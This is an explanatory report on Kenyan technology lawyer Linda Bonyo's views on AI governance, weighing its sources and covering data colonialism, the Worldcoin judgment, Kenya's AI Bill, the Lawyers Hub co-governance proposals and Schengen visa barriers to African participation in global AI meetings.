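# Linda Bonyo on AI governance and African digital sovereignty

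## Who Linda Bonyo is and where her views are recorded

Linda Bonyo is a Kenyan technology lawyer who founded Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi organisation that works on digital law and artificial intelligence (AI) policy across Africa. Her central claim is that African countries should help write the rules for AI rather than just receive rules that others have written.

Harvard Kennedy School's *Linda Bonyo*, the biography for a fellowship she holds in 2026–27, describes the aim of a policy lab she founded as positioning African nations as "rule-makers in global AI governance", though it does not present those words as a quotation from her. On 6 March 2024 she joined a panel on women and AI held by the African Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states whose AI principles many governments use. According to *Deliberate, inclusive AI policies to empower women in Africa* (2024), the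 OECD's write-up of the panel, she pointed out that Europe has been discussing data protection for over fifty years and added, "We have our own context." She asked the OECD to bring more African partners and women into its expert groups to speak about the problems women on the continent face. She also said that governments "should not attempt to ban everything" and should treat policy as an incentive for AI development. Her demand is about who writes the rules, and it is compatible with wanting fairly light regulation.

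### Career and organisations

Bonyo is an advocate of the High Court of Kenya, the title of a fully licensed Kenyan lawyer. She worked in other kinds of law before turning to technology. *Africa*, a profile for the news site We Are Tech Africa (Koba, 2022), traces her work from a children's rights foundation in 2010, through a university ombudsman's office and the anti-corruption group Transparency International, to immigration law from 2014 to 2017. Her immigration work still influences her thinking. She often cites visas as a reason Africans miss international meetings, and her Harvard project is about visa regimes and algorithmic vetting.

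The accounts of why she changed field are second-hand. The Benchmark, a Nigerian site, reports that she worried traditional practice would limit her career and noticed how few lawyers understood the new technologies. Koba quotes her as saying that policy on innovation "should be passionately pursued by lawyers", and reports her view that many lawyers, regulators and policymakers were lost in it.

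Bonyo founded Lawyers Hub in 2017 according to Koba, and in 2018 according to The Benchmark. Stanford Law School's *Linda Bonyo* states that she founded a "Lawyers innovation Hub" for technology startups in 2017, so Koba's date may refer to that hub and The Benchmark's to the wider organisation.

Lawyers Hub trains lawyers in technology law, helps startups deal with regulation and writes policy briefs. The Benchmark credits those briefs with directly influencing legislation in several African countries but names no law, so the claim is hard to check. The organisation's best-known event is the Africa Law Tech Festival, which Bonyo started in 2020 and which brings together regulators, lawyers, startups and campaigners. Koba puts the first edition at over 1,000 participants from more than 20 countries. The Benchmark gives over 11,000 from more than 75 countries for 2024, but the same paragraph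 gives 2,500 professionals for the festival's fifth year, which was also 2024. These are probably the organisers' own counts, and the two 2024 figures may measure different things, such as online and in-person attendance.

Bonyo works on AI mainly through the Africa AI Policy Lab, which publishes research and an Africa AI Governance Index. MyJoyOnline's *African AI Governance Index launches first continental AI intelligence platform* covers a separate foundation with almost the same name as the index. Kwame A. A. Opoku founded it, and it has its own policy tracker.

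Bonyo has also served on many of the committees that discuss such rules, so she has first-hand knowledge of the bodies on which she says Africans lack seats. Harvard Kennedy School lists her as a member of the African Union's working group on AI and, before that, of the technical committee for the Union's data policy framework. At the United Nations, she worked on safeguards for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity) in 2024, and in 2025 she joined a working group on data governance under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. She served on the World Economic Forum's council on technology policy from 2023 to 2025 and on its council on autonomous systems from 2025 to 2026. She has also consulted for the UN Economic Commission for Africa and for GIZ, the German development agency.

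The World Economic Forum's profile, *Linda Bonyo*, and the OECD's profile of the same name match almost sentence for sentence. Both very likely come from a text that she or Lawyers Hub supplied, as biographies of this kind usually do. The Forum can confirm her role on its own council, but for her other posts the two profiles amount to one source.

### Terms

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to decide how to govern the data, digital infrastructure and AI systems used on its territory. Data colonialism is the charge that foreign firms take data and its value from a population that gets little benefit or control in return, as colonial powers took raw materials. In *The AI Scramble*, a commentary on a Lawyers Hub report, Gichana (2026) gives the standard illustration of data from African farms, clinics and payment apps sitting on foreign-owned servers under contracts that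 foreigners drafted. Bonyo's organisation and others in the debate around her use both terms, but she used neither in the remarks that the OECD quoted.

A data protection authority is a public body that enforces a country's law on personal data. These bodies matter for AI because several African governments are writing AI rules into their data protection laws, according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026). Analysts at the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy organisation that examined seven of the countries, call this a "backdoor" way of regulating AI.

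The EU AI Act is a 2024 European Union law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. It prohibits some uses, requires extensive testing and documentation for high-risk systems, and places lighter requirements, or almost none, on limited-risk and minimal-risk systems. The Act also affects African companies that sell into the EU, so a Nairobi firm selling a high-risk system to a customer in Paris has to comply.

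The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 is a plan for member states, not a law, so its effect depends on what each government does with it. It sorts the risks of AI into four categories, and the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* puts environmental harm first among them. African civil society groups wanted more say in the strategy. Shilongo, writing with the groups Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, describes an open letter of July 2024 in which close to 45 organisations and individuals asked for full participation at the summit that was to adopt it. Bonyo sounded happier with the process and credited women with a leading part in the drafting.

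### How directly each source speaks for her

Bonyo speaks in public often and seldom publishes under her own name, so it matters a good deal who wrote a given sentence down.

The write-up of an OECD panel from March 2024 is the best single text for Linda Bonyo's views on AI policy because it quotes roughly 300 words of hers. The OECD's profile of her lists the article among her publications, but it is an unsigned summary of a panel with several speakers, and an editor has probably tidied her remarks. The panel was about women in AI, so most of what she said concerns the trouble female founders have raising money, unequal pay among software engineers, and deepfakes aimed at women in politics. Only the last few sentences deal with who makes policy. The write-up also gives no source for her claim that Ghana has the most female entrepreneurs in Africa and the least capital.

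An October 2024 article on the policy site Tech Policy Press is a less direct source. *Against All Odds* (Botti-Lodovico, 2024) reports a conversation between Bonyo and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy that funds work on AI and data. It is mostly paraphrase, with short quotations such as "AI sits on the bedrock of already broken infrastructure and data poverty." The quotations can be attributed to her, but the paraphrase needs more care because Botti-Lodovico adds background of her own, and readers can't always distinguish it from Bonyo's points. For example, one passage gives a figure of four women in every ten African judges and a recommendation to train them in technology, but only the heading above the list attributes any of this to Bonyo. Her comments on government AI safety institutes also come from this article, and only half a sentence of them is in her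 own words.

Bonyo also co-chaired the human rights cluster at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Harvard Kennedy School. A biography can establish that she held this role, but not what she argued in it. A listener's account of such a session would be a weaker source for her views than Botti-Lodovico's article, because listeners pick out what seemed striking and speakers rarely get to correct them. A chair also spends part of the session summarising what other people said.

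Of the sources for Bonyo's views, Lawyers Hub's publications are the longest and least personal. *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa* (2024) lists Bonyo, Risper Onyango and Dickson Ogugu as its editorial team, but does not say who wrote which part. Its argument is close to what she had told the OECD panel five months before, but it goes further on one point, arguing that Africa should take only a structure from the laws of the Global North, learn from the West's mistakes and "borrow only the aspects of AI that will favour our continent". It is fair to say she put her name to this position as an editor. The report is uneven as research. Its account of African AI in 2021 opens with Build Back Better, an American spending programme, and cites White House documents, which is an odd way to argue that Africa should stop looking at itself through other people's policies.

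The main proposal of the 2026 report, *Africa-Europe Cooperation on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is co-governance, in which African and European institutions would write AI rules together. Lawyers Hub launched the report in Nairobi on 12 May 2026, and four published accounts describe it. TechTrends' *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa’s Growing Influence in AI Policy* (2026) quotes only unnamed "organisers". iAfrica (2026) summarises the proposals in detail, Gichana compares them with other countries' approaches, and AFD's *Defining an alternative path for AI governance in the Global South* confirms who funded the report. All four credit Lawyers Hub, and none names an individual author or quotes Bonyo. She runs the organisation and presumably agrees with much of the report, but attributing its figures and proposals to her personally would be guesswork.

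### Signed and recorded work

Bonyo's most substantial signed work is about digital credit rather than AI governance. *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power* (2025), written with Upadhyaya and Weitzberg, examines how Kenya came to regulate small, short-term loans that people take out on their mobile phones. An algorithm scores borrowers on data such as airtime use and mobile money transfers. The three conducted 31 interviews with banks, lenders, regulators and other experts, mostly between 2021 and 2023. In December 2021, Parliament passed a law that let the central bank license previously unsupervised digital lenders. Bonyo and her co-authors concluded that the law missed most digital credit because it hardly affected partnerships between banks and the telecoms company Safaricom, which control over 80% of the market.

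They found no evidence of open lobbying by Safaricom or its partner banks. They argue instead from what political economists call structural power, meaning that a government that relies on large firms for tax, jobs and growth will tend to protect those firms' interests without being asked. They also object to accounts of African finance that treat everything as driven from abroad, and they stress the choices of Kenyan banks, regulators and officials.

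That does not fit well with talk of data colonialism, because a company in Nairobi controls the payments system, members of Kenya's elite hold its shares, and a Kenyan government was lenient with it. A country could gain complete digital sovereignty and still leave its borrowers badly protected. The paper has three authors, so it is impossible to tell how much of this emphasis is Bonyo's own, but she did sign it, and no one can show that she signed the 2026 report.

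There are few other first-hand records of her views. In November 2022, a member of KICTANet, a Kenyan mailing list on technology policy, asked whether the Worldcoin project could legally scan people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. Bonyo (2022), in *World coin collecting biometrics of Kenyans*, replied by recommending a BuzzFeed News investigation and gave no legal opinion, so although the text is certainly hers, it contains almost nothing about her views.

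Recordings are more promising. She hosts an episode on automated elections in Lawyers Hub's *The Africa Law Tech Podcast*, with guests including Irũngũ Houghton of Amnesty International Kenya, though a host mostly asks other people for their views. A 2022 conversation at re:publica, a digital policy conference in Berlin, is closer to the subject. In *Tech Policy in Africa*, re:publica announced that she and Frederike Kaltheuner, who directed a technology and human rights division, would compare African technology policy with the EU's and ask what the two have in common, but the announcement doesn't include her answers. Waguma's *Tech Shows the Way*, an interview with her during the pandemic about Kenyan lawyers taking up technology, is useful on her career but offers little on AI. Harvard Kennedy School adds that the BBC, Deutsche Welle and France 24 have carried her commentary, but gives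 no programmes or dates.

### Funding

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the 2024 Lawyers Hub report. Two months later, Yolanda Botti-Lodovico, the foundation's storytelling and advocacy lead, wrote the Tech Policy Press article. The article discloses her job and mentions another organisation that the foundation supports, but not the foundation's support for Lawyers Hub. It is the second-best source for Bonyo's views, but it is friendly to her, and nobody in it challenges her on a weak point.

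AFD, the French state's development agency, supported the 2026 report. AFD's *Economic development, digital trade and democracy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022) had already announced the agency's backing for the Africa Law Tech Festival and a joint conference at its Paris offices that June. An AFD official, Peter Addo, also spoke on the March 2024 OECD panel, which the British government supported.

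Foreign funding is common among African policy organisations and doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason for some care with particular recommendations. According to AFD's summary, the 2026 report recommends that development finance institutions, of which AFD is one, help pay for African research, regulators and public institutions. The proposal may well be good, but it would be more persuasive in a report that AFD had not funded.

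## Data colonialism, digital sovereignty and African AI regulation

The argument that foreign firms colonise African data starts with ordinary transactions. A Kenyan farmer asks a phone app about a crop disease, pays for seed with mobile money and accepts terms that nobody expects her to read. The app's owner stores records of her questions and payments on a foreign cloud company's servers. Workers in Nairobi label data and screen posts for the same industry, mostly at its lower-value end. The firm uses the data and labour to improve a product and sells it, perhaps back to Kenya. The profits help pay for the engineers and lawyers who sit on standards committees abroad, whose rules then bind African companies that try to compete.

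The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone breaking a law or meaning harm. The overall result can be lopsided even when every contract is voluntary. Bulelani Jili's *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), whose byline misspells the name as Jani, maps who controls what. American companies dominate apps and phone operating systems. Chinese companies make most of the affordable handsets and lead in building networks, and the EU supplies the model for data laws. African companies lead only in running phone and internet services, using foreign equipment.

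The argument is weakest on who profits from African data. According to Gichana's account of the 2026 Lawyers Hub report, outsiders often get a disproportionate share of the value of data from farming, finance and health. That is probably right, but it isn't a measurement. The report's estimate that Africa receives 2.5% of global AI investment shows where investors put their money, not who profits from the data. The colonial comparison is also a bit strained. Unlike exported copper, a clinic's records can stay where they are while a foreign firm trains a model on a copy. The clinic loses control and a share of the profit, so the remedy may depend more on bargaining power than on keeping data in the country.

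### Data poverty

When Bonyo told Botti-Lodovico that AI rests on "already broken infrastructure and data poverty", she was discussing the lack of African statistics that separate women from men. This shortage of data is a different problem from data colonialism, where the complaint is that outsiders take too much.

Both can be true, since a payments company may know a market trader's daily cash flow while her government can't say how many women traders got a bank loan last year. But the remedies can conflict. The remedy for scarcity is to collect and share more data, and a strict rule against sending data abroad could stop a Kenyan research group from pooling health records with Ugandan colleagues. Lelapa AI, one company Bonyo praised in that conversation, avoids some of this conflict by training language models on African languages and aiming for African ownership of the result.

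The 2024 Lawyers Hub report, which she helped edit, is also mostly about scarcity. It lists poor internet access, missing data and unreliable electricity as reasons why AI looks like a pursuit for elites, and it warns that weak governance and ethnic and religious divisions will make the damage from AI worse. It presents foreign firms favourably, citing Google's 2018 research lab in Accra as a sign of commitment to the region. By 2026, according to Gichana, Lawyers Hub was describing AI as a modern scramble for Africa. The organisation's emphasis had changed a good deal in two years, though some of the change may be due to different writers.

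### Worldcoin's iris scans

Worldcoin, which gave Kenyans cryptocurrency in exchange for iris scans, is the closest thing to a test case. In a 2022 mailing-list thread about it, Bonyo only pointed to BuzzFeed's investigation and noted that it quoted Kenya's data commissioner. Others expressed alarm. Grace Githaiga, who convenes the list, asked whether the scans could open up health records and bank accounts, and Ali Hussein wrote that the government needed to protect its citizens.

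In August 2023, five civil society organisations, including the Katiba Institute and the Law Society of Kenya, sued companies registered in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, along with a Kenyan agent. Among other things, they complained that Worldcoin's privacy policy sent disputes to arbitration outside Kenya, the kind of contract term that critics of data colonialism object to.

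On 5 May 2025, in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Aburili of the High Court of Kenya found that the companies had violated the constitutional right to privacy. They had begun collecting scans without valid registration or a proper assessment of the risks to people's data, and had shown no evidence of meeting the legal conditions for sending the scans abroad. The judge also found the consent invalid, because the tokens, worth about $50 by the applicants' estimate, pressured poor people to agree, and agents had often accepted the terms on users' behalf. The judgment described this as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". The court barred further collection on those terms and gave the companies seven days to destroy the scans under the data commissioner's supervision.

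The facts fit the charge of data colonialism very well, but the outcome fits it less well. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 already covered nearly everything Worldcoin did, and a Kenyan court applied it to companies on three continents. But enforcement was slow. In June 2022 the data commissioner told the companies to restrict their processing, but they carried on, and the judgment came almost three years after that instruction. Deleting the data also gives Kenyans no share of whatever the companies had already gained from the scans.

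In this case, law borrowed from Europe helped Kenyans regain some control over their data, which complicates the view that European rules are mainly a form of dependence. The judgment discusses two rulings of the EU's top court, *Google Spain* and *Orange România*, and Kenya's definition of consent as free, specific and informed closely resembles the European one.

### Who holds the data in digital credit

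The study of mobile phone loans that Bonyo co-wrote also complicates the argument. In it, Upadhyaya and colleagues describe how Kenyan officials and newspapers blamed the harms of digital lending on "rogue lenders", often foreign ones such as Tala and Branch, which had Silicon Valley backing, and Okash, which belonged to the Norwegian software firm Opera.

Some of the blame was fair. In 2021, Tala and Branch charged an estimated 180% annual interest, against 91% for M-Shwari and 49% for KCB M-Pesa, two products that Kenyan banks run with Safaricom. Independent lending apps also committed many of the worst privacy violations. But the banks working with Safaricom could see customers' mobile money transactions, which those apps couldn't. A Kenyan telecoms company and its partners therefore held the most detailed record of what Kenyans earn and spend by phone.

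Bonyo and her co-authors argue that the story about rogue lenders helps explain why Parliament left those partnerships out of the new law. Even for the lenders it did cover, the law changed little at first. By March 2024 the central bank had licensed 51 of 480 applicants, and the others could keep lending while they waited. A Facebook research programme helped pay for the fieldwork, though Facebook had no obvious stake in the findings.

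The focus on foreign companies shielded large domestic lenders from scrutiny. The study's remedies are consumer protection rules for all lenders, foreign or domestic, and more money for regulators.

### What the 2026 report proposes

The 2026 Lawyers Hub report also puts much of its weight on regulators. It counts about 45 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015. So at least six countries have a law and no working authority to enforce it. The report contrasts this growth with how little influence African states have over international AI standards, and it complains that the EU wrote its AI Act without African input. It makes five proposals for co-governance:

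- a regular dialogue on AI between African and European data protection authorities;
- a fund of $200 million over five years to build up AI governance in Africa;
- a joint protocol on AI in elections, in time for Africa's 2027 votes;
- African participation in the process by which the EU decides whether a country protects data well enough for Europeans' data to flow there freely;
- a joint research consortium led by African principal investigators.

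Of the proposals, the change to the EU's data decisions would probably matter most to companies, because a favourable decision removes paperwork from every contract that involves Europeans' data. It would also require the most of Brussels, which would have to let outsiders take part in decisions it now makes alone.

The fund comes to $40 million a year, or about $740,000 for each of Africa's 54 countries. If only the 39 working authorities shared it, each would get just over $1 million. That would pay for a few technical specialists and some training in a small office, but hardly for a regulator that could audit a large AI company.

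South Africa's experience suggests that money isn't the only constraint. Its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after readers found AI-generated academic and legal references in the published text. The Lawyers Hub report concludes that policymakers should check their own work as carefully as they require others to. The South African government, not Brussels or Silicon Valley, caused this failure and could have prevented it by checking the footnotes carefully before publication.

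### The compliance figure

The report puts the initial cost of complying with the EU AI Act at €193,000 to €330,000, rising above €400,000 with annual maintenance. The range matches a 2021 estimate by the Brussels think tank CEPS and its partners for the European Commission. Their estimate was for setting up a quality management system from scratch, meaning the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors a product. They estimated yearly upkeep at about €71,000, which brings the top of the range to just over €400,000.

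The number therefore applies only to companies that sell a high-risk system in the EU and have no such procedures yet. A Nairobi maker of medical software that already holds a quality certificate would pay much less, and a company selling an ordinary customer service chatbot wouldn't face this cost. But for an African startup that meets both conditions, the sum could be more than it has raised from investors.

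The estimate also predates the Act, so it can't reflect later changes. Gichana points to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, as a sign that Europeans themselves find some duties too heavy for small companies. Delaying a duty only changes when a company pays, but simpler requirements for small companies would lower their costs. The report's figure would then be too high for these companies, which are the report's main concern.

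### Bans, incentives and Kenya's AI Bill

Bonyo's call for policy that acts as an incentive and doesn't try to ban everything is easier to state than to apply. Although she insisted that Africa's context is unlike Europe's, the closest she came to giving examples of incentives in *Deliberate, inclusive AI policies to empower women in Africa* was to name two European programmes she thought Africa could learn from, Horizon Europe for research and Erasmus for education. Both are funding programmes rather than regulations. She wasn't against rules in general, since she also wanted policy frameworks that could keep up with deepfakes of women in politics.

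Later that year she told Botti-Lodovico that a presidential directive can be a fairly simple way to get government agencies to act, in this case by collecting data about women. She seems to prefer funding and executive instructions to long statutes with penalties, though a few sentences are thin evidence for that.

Senator Karen Nyamu is the sponsor of Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, which had its first reading on 2 April 2026, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a bill tracker entry by the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo. The bill would create an AI commissioner and sort systems by risk, much as the EU does. Companies with high-risk systems would have to assess the effects on safety and human rights before launch, arrange human oversight and report on compliance every year. They would also have to keep records of training data and performance for at least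 five years, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Serious offences could bring a fine of up to five million shillings (roughly $39,000), two years in prison, or both.

The bill leaves the details of what counts as high-risk to later regulations. EY expects AI in healthcare, farming and finance to qualify, which would cover much of what African startups build. The bill sets a punishment for skipping an assessment, but founders can't tell from it whether their company needs one. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, criticises the missing criteria and asks whether the existing data protection commissioner could do the new commissioner's job. It also objects that the bill came while the government was still writing the national AI policy on which such a law would normally be based. Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya’s Artificial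 Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, calls the bill a comparatively hard approach at a time when other countries favour flexible principles.

In its report, the Lawyers Hub had a narrower worry, that the commissioner would have no credibility without proper funding from the first day. Senators had broader objections. According to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026), a Senate committee rejected the bill in October 2026 because its penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation. The latest account, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026), dated 4 December, reports that the committee has recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for the national policy. The full Senate could still take up the bill,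 but its prospects look poor.

The committee's reasoning is close to what Bonyo said in 2024. The episode also weakens the idea that Europe simply exports its rules to Africa, because a Kenyan senator chose the European structure and a committee of other Kenyan senators turned it down.

### Whether sovereignty policy reduces dependence

Jili's study of Kenya found that training people, building infrastructure and passing national laws can make a country rely more on foreign companies, although much of the case for digital sovereignty assumes the opposite. The clearest example is training in AI, cybersecurity and data science. Global technology companies help run the programmes, which brings them into public institutions. The courses teach what foreign employers want, and graduates go into the lower-cost parts of the industry. The government can report progress towards sovereignty while foreigners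 still own the platforms.

Jili's essay shows convincingly that training leaves ownership unchanged. It doesn't show that training deepens dependence, because it doesn't compare the results with what Kenyan workers and ministries would have done otherwise. A data analyst who learns the trade on Microsoft's tools, for example, may later start a company that competes with Microsoft's customers. Still, the finding about ownership complicates the proposals in the 2026 Lawyers Hub report, which depend on cooperation with Europe. African leaders of the research consortium would choose its questions, but if most of the money were European, European funders could still withdraw it.

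Strict regulation can also deepen dependence. A compliance bill of €330,000 is a third of the yearly revenue of a company that earns €1 million, but about 0.003% of the revenue of one that earns €10 billion. If Kenya copied the European duties and compliance cost about as much as in Europe, Google could comply, but a startup in Mombasa might give up. Gichana similarly warns that such requirements may shut African firms out altogether.

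*How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, from ECDPM, a think tank on Africa-Europe relations, is more favourable to the European model. It recommends the AI Act to both regions as a guide to assessing high-risk systems such as biometric identification. The Worldcoin case supports this recommendation, since a serious assessment before the first scan might have prevented the litigation. The two positions are compatible if the heavy duties apply to a short, definite list of dangerous uses, which Kenya's bill did not contain.

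In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Tumbridge and Peake (2026) recount in *Digital Explainer* that Anthropic announced it would disable them for all users. The order wasn't aimed at Africa, but it is the best reply to sceptics of digital sovereignty. However long the suspension lasted, a hospital in Kisumu that had built a service on either model would have had no say in the decision and no Kenyan authority to appeal to.

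The episode shows that dependence on foreign models is risky, but it supports only some of the policies proposed in the name of sovereignty. A data protection law can't keep a foreign model running, and neither can an AI commissioner or a seat on a standards committee. A country would need a second supplier, or a model it can run on its own machines. Kenya's national AI strategy does aim for local infrastructure and African-language datasets, but the difficulty is cost. Tumbridge and Peake report that Britain announced £400 million for domestic AI chips alone, well over twice what Lawyers Hub proposes to spend on AI governance across Africa over five years. Its proposed $40 million a year could realistically pay for better regulators, who might have stopped Worldcoin sooner but could have done nothing about Fable 5.

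## African participation in global AI governance

Bonyo's explanation for Africa's weak influence over international AI rules is more practical than most talk of sovereignty, and it is her most concrete argument and the easiest to check. She argues that a country can belong to every relevant organisation and still go unheard because its experts can't get visas, pay for flights or raise enough money to keep a company going.

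A refused visa can indirectly lead to a worse rule. Suppose an expert group in Geneva is drafting guidance on how to test medical chatbots, and a doctor in Dakar has records showing that one of them misinterprets messages from patients who write in Wolof. The consulate refuses her a visa, or grants it the day after the meeting. Her government sends a diplomat who already lives in Geneva, also covers trade and disarmament, and has never seen the records. The group has test results only in English and French, so it recommends testing in those languages. Two years later, Senegal adopts the guidance because it can't afford to write its own, and a hospital buys a chatbot that passed without having to be tested in Wolof.

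Nobody in this story meant to exclude Senegal. The doctor's refused visa may not affect the final text, since she could email her records or speak by video, a colleague from another country might raise the same problem, or the group might have heard her out and ignored her anyway. A refused visa does the most damage when the missing person has evidence that nobody else has and the text can still be changed.

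### Money, travel and women

At the OECD–African Union panel in March 2024, Bonyo applied the argument to women. *Deliberate, inclusive AI policies to empower women in Africa* quotes her as saying that raising capital is one of the hardest things for African women who start AI companies, and that better participation "includes such simple things as travel support and visas". She made these points alongside her request for more Africans in OECD expert groups, who would need to be able to travel to the groups' meetings.

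Participation in AI governance depends partly on capital. A large company can employ people to attend policy meetings, while the founder of a five-person startup loses a week's work by attending. Founders also have to travel to raise money. Botti-Lodovico reports from the October 2024 interview that some African women can't reach Y Combinator, a Californian startup programme, or other Silicon Valley investors. Many run informal businesses and struggle to open bank accounts, and venture capital firms tend to look to male founders in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Egypt.

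Some of the barriers originate in African countries, including, according to the interview, local laws that require women to get their husbands' permission before applying for a visa. Botti-Lodovico doesn't name the countries, so how common these laws are is unclear, but European consulates and UN agencies can't repeal them. Easier visas also wouldn't change who studies AI. At the OECD panel, Conrad Tucker of Carnegie Mellon University Africa said that women made up about 27% of its students.

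Bonyo's remedies in the interview include travel funding from multilateral bodies and better data on women. The data matter for participation too, because a committee will ask for figures if a delegate says that credit-scoring software rejects women traders more often than men.

Bonyo cites women's role in drafting the African Union's AI strategy, including that of the consultant Rachel Adams, as a success. She calls it "the most successful show of how far AI has come within the African continent". It is a fair example of Africans writing their own text, but weaker evidence that a different group of drafters produces different rules, because Bonyo doesn't identify any passage in the interview that women's involvement changed.

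### The Geneva claim

On 7 July 2026, Bonyo co-chaired the human rights session of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance with Óscar López, Spain's digital minister. The United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, an automatic transcript that misspells her name in several ways, records that she opened by acknowledging Africans and others from the Global South who "had difficult time getting here using visas", and promised to speak for them. In closing, she said a report by a Geneva organisation, whose name she had forgotten, had found that "51% of AI governance conversations this year happened in Geneva", and she concluded that a lack of visas locked out the rest of the world.

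The claim soon changed as others repeated it. In *The Future of AI Is Being Written. Is Africa Holding the Pen?*, Nancy Muriithi, who attended as a fellow of the ethics organisation Globethics, recalls Bonyo saying that over half of these conversations happen in Geneva while Africa has some of the highest visa refusal rates. Bonyo's closing remarks include the Geneva figure but don't compare refusal rates. She may have made that comparison at another point that week. Globethics' *Civil Society Takes Its Seat at the AI Governance Table* then presented the claim as Muriithi's own words. None of the three sources names the report behind the Geneva figure.

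Such a share would also be hard to calculate. Someone would have to decide whether a side event with twenty people counts as much as a month of negotiations in Brussels. And Bonyo was speaking halfway through the year, during Geneva's busiest week for AI, so even a careful count up to that day would probably have exaggerated the city's share for the whole year.

A more modest version of the claim is well supported. In *Geneva AI Governance Week*, the Inter-Parliamentary Union describes three major events in one week as the largest concentration of international AI governance activity to date, and expects the results to set the terms for national laws. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that G7 leaders had met AI executives a few weeks earlier in Évian, on the French side of Lake Geneva. Geneva's exact share of these meetings may not matter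 much, because Évian, Brussels and Geneva are all in the Schengen area, where countries share a short-stay visa, so one refusal can keep a person out of all three.

"Locked out" is too strong, however. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. The Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the event as hybrid, starting at 8 a.m. Nairobi time, and the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), describes regional and virtual consultations from January onwards. These options help, but remote participants miss the informal conversations at the venue, and a speaker from the Association for Progressive Communications pointed out in Bonyo's session that many communities lack the connectivity to take part at all.

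The count of delegations also doesn't show who was missing. Many African governments keep permanent missions in Geneva, and their diplomats don't need a new visa for each meeting. The visa problem therefore mainly affects campaigners, researchers, founders and specialists from ministries at home, the people most likely to know how a system works in practice.

### Schengen refusal rates

The claim about refusals is much stronger. *EU Compliant Travel Insurance is Mandatory for Schengen Visa Applicants* (2026), a guide from the insurer AXA, tabulates the European Commission's figures for 2025, which the Commission published in May 2026. Eight of the ten places with the highest refusal rates are African, and the other two are Bangladesh and Pakistan.

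The Kenyan rate in the table below is for 2024 and comes from Kenyans.co.ke's *Why 29% of Kenyan Applications for Schengen Visas Are Being Rejected*. The South African rate is calculated from the numbers of applications and visas in Travel News' *SA Schengen visa demand rises*. China's rate comes from VisasNews' *More than 10 million Schengen visas issued in 2025*, which gives a slightly higher world average of 14.8%.

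| Where people applied | Refusal rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comoros | 55% | AXA |
| Senegal | 51.9% | AXA |
| Nigeria | 47.9% | AXA |
| Ghana | 46.5% | AXA |
| Algeria | 31.3% | AXA |
| Kenya (2024) | 29.1% | Kenyans.co.ke |
| Morocco | 19.2% | AXA |
| World | 14.6% | AXA |
| South Africa | about 6% | Travel News |
| China | just over 4% | VisasNews |

Applicants in Senegal and Nigeria faced more than three times the average refusal rate, and Kenyans about twice. But the problem varies by country. A South African researcher has better odds than the average applicant worldwide, and *Visa Schengen* (Dejoui, 2026) found an eightfold gap between South Africa and Senegal in the 2024 data.

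The visa refusal rates count applications by where people made them, so a Nigerian living in London appears under Britain. They also combine tourists and visiting relatives with conference delegates, who usually have an official invitation and may well be refused less often. Anyone going only to Geneva applies to Switzerland, which refused 12.5% of its applicants worldwide, a little below the average. On the other hand, the rates leave out people who couldn't get an appointment, whose visa came too late or who never applied. High rates don't prove unfair treatment, since the applications may be weaker. Fairness matters less for Bonyo's argument, because a refused delegate misses the meeting whatever the consulate's reason.

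Camara reports in *Visas Schengen* that rejected visa applicants worldwide lost €157.1 million in 2025, or about €90 per refusal. A flight and a week in a Geneva hotel cost far more, so for poor organisations, travel costs may be a bigger barrier than visa refusals.

Moving the meetings would help only if Africans could more easily get visas for the new location. The next Global Dialogue is in New York in May 2027. The US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* shows that in fiscal 2025 the United States refused visitor visas to 74% of Senegalese applicants, 65% of Rwandans and 39% of Tanzanians. Even for South Africans, the rate was nearly 12%. Government delegates normally travel to UN meetings on a different class of visa, so the refusals would again mainly affect other participants. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Executive Summary ARP 65* (2025) recommends holding more AI meetings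 in developing countries. Nairobi, which already hosts one of the UN's main offices, would be an obvious choice.

### Algorithms in the visa system

In Geneva, Bonyo also demanded "algorithmic openness around visa processes". She said that algorithms already determine whether people travel, and asked the Global North to reconsider the algorithms it outsources. The visa system is therefore a subject for AI governance as well as an obstacle to taking part in it.

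It is also the subject of her fellowship project, which Harvard Kennedy School lists as "The age of surveillance mobility: Visa regimes, algorithmic vetting and the extraction imperative". The title echoes Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Zuboff uses "extraction imperative" for the pressure on companies to collect ever more data about people's behaviour. Bonyo presumably means that governments and their contractors do something similar with visas, collecting fingerprints, bank statements and travel histories from people who have no real choice. The fellowship runs into 2027, and only the project's title is available so far.

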